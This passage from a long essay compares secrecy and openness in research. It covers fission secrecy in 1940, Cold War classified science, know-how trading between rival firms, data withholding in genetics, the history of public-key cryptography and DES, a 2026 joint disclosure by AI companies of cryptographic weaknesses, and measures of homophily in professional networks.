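Joliot refused. His team believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared that losing the credit would make it harder to fund work on nuclear power. A news release had also misled them into thinking that Americans had already announced the French team's main result. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and the team would have found it more plausible from Fermi or Niels Bohr. On 22 April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

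A pact like this fails if one capable laboratory stays out. If ten laboratories decide independently and each has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only about 60%.

A second attempt succeeded in the summer of 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee released the papers it thought harmless and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Weart dates the proposal to about the beginning of June, while Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, puts it in April.

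By June Germany was defeating France, and many physicists had changed their minds about secrecy. A letter in *Physical Review* that month also alarmed them. In it, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson (who later attacked the NIH groups as editor of *Science*) reported the first step towards making plutonium, without having seen its connection with fission research. Physicists outside the secrecy network couldn't easily tell which results its members wanted to protect.

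Cooperation with Breit was voluntary. The withheld papers appeared in 1946, according to APS News (2024). Szilard had recognised that the wait would be hardest on physicists who were not yet well known, and he suggested paying them extra. The government committee he approached left everything to the physicists.

### The carbon result and the missing papers

The strongest argument for restricting research comes from a single measurement that physicists kept secret. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded him to do so. Later that year German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many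 neutrons. They chose deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, as their moderator instead and never got enough of it.

Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. That caution seems right, because Germany would still have had to build a reactor and then a bomb. People on Szilard's side were also misled by the secrecy. French physicists who escaped to Britain were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them in thinking that carbon was an unlikely choice.

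Secrecy also left a gap in the journals. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one, according to Scientific Russia's profile of him. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project, so we can't tell how much difference his inference made.

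A gap in publication is most revealing in a busy field. If journals normally print two papers a month on a topic, at random times, the chance of seeing none for three months is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. If they normally print one every six months, the chance is about 61%, and a reader would learn almost nothing from the gap. Breit's committee let some papers through, but evidently not enough to hide the gap from Flerov. TIME reported during the war that *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice because there was so little non-secret research.

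### The weapons laboratories

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave nuclear secrecy a legal basis. Scientists in the US national laboratories then formed what Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, calls a classified community, with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Secret publishing has continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* describes a peer-reviewed journal that only people with clearance can read.

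To see classified material, a researcher needs both a clearance and a specific reason to see it, known as a "need to know". If 100 researchers can all talk to each other, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If their employer divides them into ten closed groups of ten, only 450 pairs can talk. A spy in one group then learns a tenth as much, but a researcher with half of a solution is unlikely to be in the same group as the person with the other half.

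Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, reports that the government released engineering designs for one wartime method of separating uranium only in 1952, and the process for producing uranium metal in 1956. Outsiders therefore waited at least seven and eleven years after the wartime work, compared with about five months for a typical paper in the NIH groups.

Some scientists who did classified research became outsiders in their own disciplines. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, quotes interviews that describe academic scientists refusing to send preprints to anyone doing such research. In one of the interviews, a weapons designer said, "There's no peer review of the work that's done here." The group probably chose the most critical quotations, and the secret journals and committees did review at least some classified work.

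Galison blames secrecy for protecting projects that open review would have stopped, such as a nuclear-powered aircraft and the X-ray laser. He also lists a Navy attack aircraft that cost $2.7 billion and a missile that cost $3.9 billion, both of which failed. But open projects fail too, and he doesn't compare the failure rates. Officials put the US government's cost of keeping classified documents secure at $5.5 billion in 2001, but nobody has measured the value of the discoveries that scientists missed because they couldn't read those documents.

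### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

In the early 1980s some US officials wanted tighter controls on universities because the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It found a serious leak of technology, mostly through equipment purchases, spying and illegal trade. The panel found no documented case, among the damaging losses it examined, that resulted directly from open scientific communication.

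This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a Soviet engineer who learned from a journal would leave much less trace than one who bought a machine. The panel accepted that open communication had transferred a lot of information, but it was more worried about know-how, which foreign visitors could pick up by working in a laboratory for a long time, much as Collins's laser builders did.

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

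- It was developing rapidly, with a short time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The last condition is sensible but hard to judge in advance. In 1940 a panel might have released the carbon result because it reasonably assumed that German physicists could measure it themselves.

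For a small "gray area" of work that met all four conditions but didn't warrant classification, the panel would have let the funding agency see manuscripts and request, but not order, changes within 60 days. Otherwise, the panel preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead of the Soviet Union instead of hiding things from it. It argued that secrecy would slow research, let errors survive and discourage good students, but it didn't measure any of these effects. Its main example was the transistor. American firms shared information about it freely in the early 1950s, and the United States came to dominate electronics and computing. That fits the argument, though the country had many other advantages at the time.

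Three years later the Reagan administration adopted a simpler rule. Under the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the results of federally funded research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government had to classify them. Agencies were to decide this before awarding a grant, so researchers would usually know in advance whether they could publish.

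The directive left no official category between open and secret, but it allowed exceptions under existing laws. Physics Today called this a loophole and reported that the president's national security adviser had reminded agencies they could still use those laws to control unclassified information. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The policy doesn't apply to research that companies pay for and keep to themselves.

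### Engineers at rival steel mills

Engineers often share useful knowledge with competitors, even though their companies have a reason to keep it secret. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American firms that made steel from scrap in small mills. He selected the four largest firms and randomly chose six others. All ten said they traded know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up its equipment. The eleventh firm, which he added because others had named it as an exception, said it had nothing to learn from them.

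Engineers built up contacts at conferences and phoned them when they had a problem. The person they called would help if the information wasn't vital to their own firm and the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Nobody kept a record of favours, but people felt strongly obliged to return them.

Von Hippel explained this with a simple model. Two mills each have an improvement that the other lacks. Each improvement is worth R to a mill even if its rival also uses it, and an extra ΔR if the rival doesn't. The first mill's payoffs are:

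| | Rival shares | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Mill shares** | 2R | R |
| **Mill keeps quiet** | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

The mill gains ΔR by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does. If both mills share, each gets 2R, and if neither does, each gets R + ΔR. Trading therefore pays in the long run if R is greater than ΔR and the mills expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each improvement saves $100,000 a year, and having it exclusively is worth another $20,000. Each mill gains $200,000 if they trade and $120,000 if they don't. If exclusivity is worth $150,000 instead, they do better by keeping quiet.

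The model fits what aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students. The engineers normally shared most know-how, stopped when their firms were about to compete for a large government contract, and started again after someone had won it. Firms may also share information about safety hazards. Von Hippel's example was the danger of dioxin in the chemical industry.

The model may also explain why Collins's laser builders preferred to help people who could offer something in return, since a firm that helps anyone else gives up ΔR and gets nothing back.

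Von Hippel's study is stronger evidence that such trading exists than of how common it is. If a fifth of all firms refused to trade, a random sample of six would still contain only traders about 26% of the time. The practice also varied by industry. In his pilot interviews, it seemed widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered metals.

*Open versus closed innovation* describes a 1920s race to build the first continuous mill for rolling wide steel strip. A firm that worked closely with its equipment suppliers beat one that kept its work secret. The two firms may have differed in other ways, and sharing with a supplier is less risky than sharing with a rival.

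### Withheld data in biology

By the 1990s many American biologists had commercial interests too. Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) surveyed 2,167 life scientists at leading research universities. In the previous three years, about 20% had delayed publishing a result by more than six months, for reasons that included patents and protecting their lead. About 9% had refused to share results with other academics. The researchers concluded that withholding was not widespread but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial scientists, who were probably the ones others most wanted to hear from.

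Eric Campbell, a colleague of Blumenthal's, led a later survey of 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 universities with the most NIH funding (Harvard Gazette, *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics*, 2002). Of the geneticists who had asked another academic for data or materials behind a published result, 47% had been refused at least once in three years.

Refusals were rarer than this suggests. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) also reports that only 10% of requests failed. If every request had a 10% chance of failing, someone who made six would have a 47% chance of at least one refusal. Only 12% of geneticists admitted to refusing a request. Some may have forgotten or preferred not to say, but a few popular laboratories could also have refused many people.

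Of the geneticists, 28% said these refusals had left them unable to confirm published research. This is a more direct measure of harm to science than anything in the Corson report, although it relies on scientists' memories and doesn't show how many of those results were wrong. Of those who had withheld something, 80% said it would have taken too much effort to produce, 64% said they were protecting a junior colleague's ability to publish, and 53% said they were protecting their own. Paying for the work of sharing might therefore achieve more than appealing to scientists' principles.

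Researchers also held back unpublished results. In one study, more than 1,800 life scientists were asked whether they had left such information out of conversations or seminars, according to ScienceBlog's *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers trainees*. *Codifying Collegiality* reports that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data, counting several kinds of withholding. Campbell and Bendavid surveyed 79 heads of university patenting and licensing offices. Nearly all agreed that academics should share freely with each other after publication, but only about 30% thought they should do so before.

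Junior researchers also faced refusals. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* surveyed 1,077 doctoral students and postdocs in the life sciences in 2003 and found that 23% had asked for information or materials and not received them. They had probably made fewer requests than established scientists, so the lower figure doesn't mean they were treated better.

### The Bermuda Principles

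Geneticists had already tried to remedy this problem for DNA sequence data. In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should automatically release any assembled sequence longer than 1,000 bases, preferably within 24 hours, and publish finished sequences immediately. A newcomer could then read the data as soon as a famous geneticist could, without asking anyone.

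The main funders made rapid release a condition of their grants, and the project's large sequencing centres generally complied. Celera Genomics, a company racing to sequence the same genome, used the project's public data but put its own on a company website, with restrictions. The openness was therefore one-sided, as Joliot had feared in 1939 that secrecy would be.

The rule suited sequencing because a few well-funded centres produced data in a standard form, and anyone could check a public database to see whether they had released it. It would be much harder to require biologists to release half-formed ideas or failed experiments within a day.

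Elsewhere in genetics, sharing still depended on the authors. *Mine, Yours, Ours?* examined published studies of human genetic variation and found that 23.2% of the datasets were not available with the paper. The researchers repeatedly emailed all the authors of those datasets and obtained fewer than three in ten of them, leaving 16.6% of all the datasets unavailable.

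## Secret and open cryptography

In the 1970s, government and university cryptographers solved some of the same problems without reading each other's work. Both groups dated their papers, and the government eventually released a few of its papers, so we can calculate how far ahead the government researchers were. This is rarely possible for classified research.

### Encryption without a shared secret

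Two people who wanted to write to each other in code used to have to share a secret key. Armed forces had to produce, deliver and guard huge numbers of these keys. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving each person a public key that locks messages and a private one that unlocks them. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares a person's public key to a stock of their open padlocks at the post office. Anyone can snap one shut on a box, but only the owner can open it.

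James Ellis had the idea at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that it came from a 1944 report by Bell Telephone Laboratories. The report described how someone receiving a phone call could add noise to the line so that an eavesdropper couldn't make out the speech, and then subtract the noise. Ellis realised that the two sides needn't share a secret if the recipient takes part in the encryption. University researchers were unlikely to get the idea the same way, because the US government, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, had promptly classified the Bell report.

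In January 1970 Ellis wrote a secret report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, with a proof that such a system could exist in theory. It used impossibly large tables of numbers, and Ellis didn't know enough number theory to find a practical version. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, supplied one. With unrealistically small numbers, it works like this:

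1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and sends out their product, N = 33.
2. The sender raises the message, say 2, to the power of N, divides by N and sends the remainder. For 2³³ the remainder is 8.
3. The recipient uses the primes to work out two exponents, 7 and 1. Dividing 8⁷ by 11 leaves 2, and dividing 8¹ by 3 also leaves 2. The only number below 33 that fits both is 2, the original message.

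An eavesdropper sees 33 and 8 but needs the primes to decode the message. Factoring 33 is easy, but factoring the product of two primes gets much harder as the primes get larger.

Two months later, Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, described another method, which he later simplified. Both sides know a number x. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ. Each can then calculate

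(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ

and use the result as a key. They use a kind of arithmetic in which it is hard to work back from xᵃ to a.

### How far ahead the secret side was

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed with RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed people on both sides, the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen classified material. Most of the dates in this table come from Ellis. The last row is explained below.

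| Finding | Secret side | Open side | Secret side's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |
| Knapsack encryption | Not found | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | None |
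| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, 1990 | About 16 years |

Williamson thought of the key exchange long before he wrote it down, so the real lead was more than three months. It was probably less than three years, because Ellis says the idea came after the January 1974 note. The knapsack method, which Hellman devised with his student Ralph Merkle, turned out to be weak.

GCHQ was much slower to publish. Ellis wrote his history in 1987, but GCHQ didn't release it until 1997, after his death. GCHQ published his 1970 papers only in 2016, after its director gave a speech at MIT (The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*).

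GCHQ did very little with its lead. It seriously considered using Cocks's method but decided that it was too expensive, which Cocks considers correct for the time (Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*). Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he couldn't prove that his method was secure. He knew that published research on the difficulty of computations might help, but regretted lacking the background to understand it. Ellis thought a closed community of cryptographers could be large enough to maintain the quality of its work. Williamson's note suggests that GCHQ's community was too small, or at least that it needed a mathematician from outside.

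The open researchers also went further than GCHQ with digital signatures, in which the owner marks a document with the private key and anyone can check the mark with the public one. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing both digital signatures and public-key cryptography, and most internet security protocols now rely on both. Ellis's history of GCHQ's methods doesn't include a signature scheme. When they met in 1982, Ellis told Diffie, "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

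### Differential cryptanalysis

Codebreaking had the longest lead in the table. A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it for civilian use in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in bits of a secret key and looks up the results in tables called S-boxes.

Differential cryptanalysis compares the encrypted versions of two messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For messages a and b and an unknown key k,

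(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input. Some input differences make certain output differences unusually likely. For one input difference in the first S-box, eight of the 32 pairs of inputs give the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give two. The attacker follows the likely differences through the rounds and, with enough pairs of messages, can work out the key.

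Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret, because disclosing them would have revealed the technique and weakened America's lead in cryptography. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir write that IBM kept the secret for 18 years, counting up to Coppersmith's disclosure.

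Unlike GCHQ, IBM used its discovery. Biham and Shamir's attack on DES needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on a machine that holds the secret key, so Coppersmith reasonably called it infeasible. But IBM and the NSA didn't warn other designers. NTT presumably knew nothing about the technique, and people who relied on a weaker cipher in those years were exposed to anyone who knew it.

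Outsiders suspected that the unexplained S-boxes hid a deliberate weakness. They were wrong about that, but they had good reason to be wary of the NSA. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so losing eight bits made DES 256 times easier to break by brute force. In 1979 the NSA's director publicly denied that the agency had weakened the standard. Without knowing IBM's reasons for the design, outsiders had no good way to tell which features protected them.

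Still, the government published the DES algorithm itself, which gave academics something to attack. *Data Encryption Standard*, from the US standards agency NIST, quotes a statement that DES "did more to galvanize the field of cryptanalysis than anything else".

### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, but a Senate committee found that he had written on his own initiative.

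Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. Physicists outside the secrecy network of 1940 had the same difficulty, since a list of forbidden topics is itself useful intelligence.

Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal but couldn't rule out a prosecution. He advised Hellman's students not to give their own talks at a symposium at Cornell that October, partly because a long court case would be harder on a young PhD student than on a tenured professor. Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and none of the three was prosecuted.

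By then it was probably too late to stop the ideas from spreading. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, including strangers. They received 7,000 requests. A private mailing list would have reached far fewer people.

The government then used patent law. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to tell anyone except federal agents how the device worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, set no time limit and offered no route of appeal, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). Three engineers in Seattle received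 a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After widely reported protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

### Prepublication review

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in the summer of 1977. He first sought a law restricting cryptographic research, a bill that NSA historians later described as "dead on arrival". In 1979 he publicly appealed to researchers, warning that unrestrained discussion of cryptology could seriously damage the government's ability to intercept messages and protect its own.

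The NSA also tried to influence grants. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, that publishing the results of projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest could harm national security. The NSA offered to discuss funding the projects itself. Adleman feared that his work would be classified. Both men eventually got NSF grants. The NSA had earlier approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, because his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

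The American Council on Education set up a study group in 1980 to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it had no clearance to see the evidence for secrecy and so couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would return the papers promptly with any requests for cuts, changes or delay, and explain its requests as far as possible. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but compliance would be voluntary even after an appeal.

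Davida was the only one of the nine members to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge directly useful in real systems, that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory, and that the NSA could cite the group's report to support controls. The journal *Cryptologia* published his dissent in 1981 (Peter, *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*).

By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers for review, and the NSA thought two of them, or 4%, affected national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction but doesn't say what, if anything, the authors changed. The low figure suggests that review was a small burden for most authors. It doesn't show that only 4% of all papers were sensitive, because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit their papers.

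The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through because journal referees would read each paper at the same time as NSA staff. A bigger gap was that review started only when a paper was finished. Hellman pointed out that researchers barred from publishing a paper could "give 100 talks before they submit it". Physical scientists in the 1960s typically gave their first informal report more than a year before publication. The scheme lasted about a decade, and Inman said it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

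The compulsory review that Davida feared did not come about in that time, perhaps partly because people like him had objected so loudly.

### Conferences open to strangers

In the early 1980s only a few dozen researchers worked on open cryptography, and most of them were colleagues, according to Wallerstein. They published fewer than 100 papers a year and could easily have stayed a small private circle.

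Instead they organised public meetings, so many in a short time that people at Crypto '82, a conference in Santa Barbara, thought someone should coordinate them. David Chaum, the organiser, proposed an international association, and a planning committee of seven met on the last day. According to the contemporary reports in *Accounts of IACR Formation*, the committee planned to schedule conferences and publish a bulletin announcing them. Its members included Diffie, people from several companies and a researcher from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons, so the open community didn't exclude everyone with ties to secret work.

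The association now called IACR held a European meeting in Udine, Italy, in March 1983. The organisers gave out the limited places first come, first served, so a stranger who wrote in early could get one, whereas applicants to a Gordon conference needed the chair's approval. IACR still runs the Crypto and Eurocrypt conferences.

Academic cryptographers also developed ideas that those working in secret didn't seem to want. In *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?*, Aaronson discusses a declassified document in which an NSA writer mocked the "philosophic wing" of academic cryptography. That wing produced zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. Three of its members later won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. Aaronson accepts that none of this work was of immediate interest to the NSA.

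### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. In a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026), they wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't calculate the lead as they can for GCHQ.

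The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to these standards faster and moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders had already received confusing advice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but the same day it and two other agencies issued a notice saying they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if only a few well-equipped attackers could use the weaknesses, but people who can't see the findings have to guess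 whether that is the case.

A little over four months earlier, Anthropic had published in full its attacks on two other cryptographic schemes. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the keys. Checking the AES result took more expert work. Researchers without access to the December findings can't check them in either way.

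The different treatment makes sense. Publishing an attack on a cipher that nobody uses yet improves the next design. Green argued, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is choosing new standards. Once banks and hospitals rely on a cipher, publishing an attack on it also helps thieves until everyone has replaced it.

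### Security against openness

Secrecy is most useful when it gives people time to make a specific repair. If other laboratories together have a 5% chance each month of finding the same weakness, the chance that none of them finds it is about 70% over seven months and less than 9% over four years. The 5% is invented, but two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, so the true figure may not be small. Withholding the methods is therefore a poor substitute for finishing the switch quickly.

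The companies' approach has a clear advantage over IBM's in the 1970s because the companies told people to move to something safer. Rivals also learn from the warning that there is a weakness to find. Giving the warning still seems worthwhile, since defenders who don't know about a weakness have no reason to hurry.

In the 1970s the NSA instead wanted to keep foreign governments from learning how to make better codes and break American ones. It had reason to worry, because governments keep coding machines for decades. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War. Even Hellman accepted that secret cryptography had been enormously useful in that war.

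But businesses and private citizens also needed protection. A 1981 report for the US Commerce Department, published by its telecommunications agency, NTIA, argued that policy should account for civilian needs such as electronic payments and confidential records. Wallerstein noted that too much secrecy could itself harm national security by leaving companies open to sabotage.

Publication seems to have done less damage than Inman feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and others were slow to adopt the new methods, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had expected. He said that, in hindsight, he would have asked how quickly strong encryption could be available to protect companies as well as the government. Hellman regretted listening to his ego during the dispute instead of trying to work out what was right.

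Inman's change of mind is good evidence for openness, because he was admitting that his own side had misjudged the risk. It doesn't prove that earlier publication would have done much good. Even if GCHQ had published Cocks's note in 1973, computers were slow and few companies would have wanted the method. But academics would have had about three more years to work on it, which might have led to digital signatures and better protocols sooner.

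Secrecy also makes official advice hard to trust. The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and a standard that is ideal for one job may be terrible for the other. According to Susan Landau's *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency promoted an algorithm in the 2000s that was insecure against its own eavesdroppers, while also helping to secure private communications. Someone who knows this history might reasonably hesitate when the NSA recommends a new standard for reasons it won't publish. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards, which makes the advice easier to trust because both companies would suffer if it were bad.

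### Results that nobody has released

The leads in the table probably understate how long outsiders take to catch up. We can calculate a lead only if someone has disclosed the secret discovery and outsiders have found the same thing. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when there is nothing more to gain by keeping it, so the most useful secrets are the least likely to appear in the table.

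Even if agencies disclosed every secret discovery that outsiders later repeated, the average lead calculated from those cases would be too low. In a simple model, outsiders rediscover secret results at a steady rate, taking 20 years on average. Twenty years after a batch of secret discoveries, outsiders have repeated 63% of them, with an average lead of only about 8 years. The other 37% are still secret, so a historian using only the known cases would underestimate the average lead by more than half.

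The evidence is also biased the other way, because GCHQ had good reason to announce that it had invented public-key cryptography first, but a secret agency gains nothing by listing the ideas it missed. Ellis's remark about the knapsack method is a rare admission of a missed idea.

In 2025 the NSA declassified Glenn Stahly's *Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis*, which covers 1937 to 1987. The released version has "a lot of redactions", according to a Bruce Schneier blog post reproduced in Vumetric's *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)* (2025). Some of the redacted material was at least 38 years old, more than twice the longest lead in the table.

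## Statistics and experiments on who is left out

Informal networks seldom keep a list of who has access, so anyone who suspects that one leaves out women, ethnic minorities or people at minor universities has to check by looking at who talks to whom.

People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. News that passes between friends and colleagues in an invisible college therefore tends to stay among similar people.

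### How much is just group size

Suppose that 80% of the researchers in a field are men and that 88% of men's ties are to other men. Most of this needs no explanation, since 80% of men's ties would be to men even if everyone chose contacts at random. To measure the excess, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010) use an index that James Coleman introduced in 1958:

(H − w) / (1 − w)

H is the share of a group's ties that stay inside the group, and w is the group's share of the population. The index is 0 if people mix at random and 1 if the group has no outside ties at all. For the men in this field it is

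(0.88 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.4

so they are 40% of the way from random mixing to complete separation.

If everyone has the same number of ties, 52% of women's ties must be to women, and their index is also 0.4. A man is then about 1.8 times as likely as a woman to have a tie to any particular man in the field. How much news women miss depends on who has the news. If nine of the ten leading researchers are men, and ties are otherwise random, a woman has about a quarter fewer ties to those ten than a man.

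The index can mislead when groups differ in size. Currarini and colleagues calculated it for racial groups in 84 American schools and found it was highest for middle-sized groups. Their fitted curve gives about 0.13 for a group making up 5% of a school and 0.52 for one making up 45%. If scientists behave similarly, the index could rise as more women join a field, even if nobody has become more biased.

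A high index doesn't prove that people prefer their own kind either. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed decades of research on homophily and stressed that the excess also includes the effects of where people work and what else they have in common. Suppose half the researchers in the same imaginary field work on a topic where 95% are men, and half on one where 65% are. If they choose contacts at random within their own topic, the men's index is 0.14, about a third of the 0.4, without any preference for men. But two equally large topics could never produce more than 0.25, even if one had no women, so the rest of the 0.4 would need another explanation.

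In *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009) found that American high school students preferred friends of their own race and were also more likely to meet them. An event open to everyone can change whom people meet, but it may do little to change whom they choose to talk to there.

McPherson and colleagues found that race was the biggest divide in American networks. Only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of the share expected if people chose confidants at random. Among managers and entrepreneurs, men's networks had a larger share of their own sex than women's did, especially for advice and mentoring. Women turned to men when they wanted to get something done or reach more distant sources of information. Few of the people in these studies were scientists, but the pattern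 among men would put women at a disadvantage in any field where men have most of the early news.

### Grants and company boards

In 1995 a Swedish court ordered the country's Medical Research Council to release its reviewers' scores for 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Fifty-two of the applicants were women, and they won four of the fellowships. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) compared the scores with what each applicant had published. Its main measure gave a paper one point for each citation that an average paper in the same journal received in a year. The average applicant's papers totaled 40 points.

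Reviewers rated competence from 0 to 4. Among applicants with equally good publications, men scored 0.21 higher than women, and people with a personal link to a committee member scored 0.22 higher than those without one. To make up for having no link, an applicant needed about 67 more publication points, or roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*.

Women were about as likely as men to have a contact on the committees (12% against 13%). Being a woman and lacking a contact were separate disadvantages, and most of the women had both.

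Wennerås and Wold found that applicants with links to committee members received a bonus on top of what their publications earned. These applicants had also published more, as one would expect if the best young scientists train in the best laboratories, whose heads sit on committees, but their publications don't explain the bonus. Reviewers may have heard good things about them that were true and didn't show in their publications. Even then, an equally good applicant whom nobody on the committee knew would have lost out. The estimate is imprecise because only about 14 applicants had links, and the bonus could plausibly have been worth anything from 29 to 105 points.

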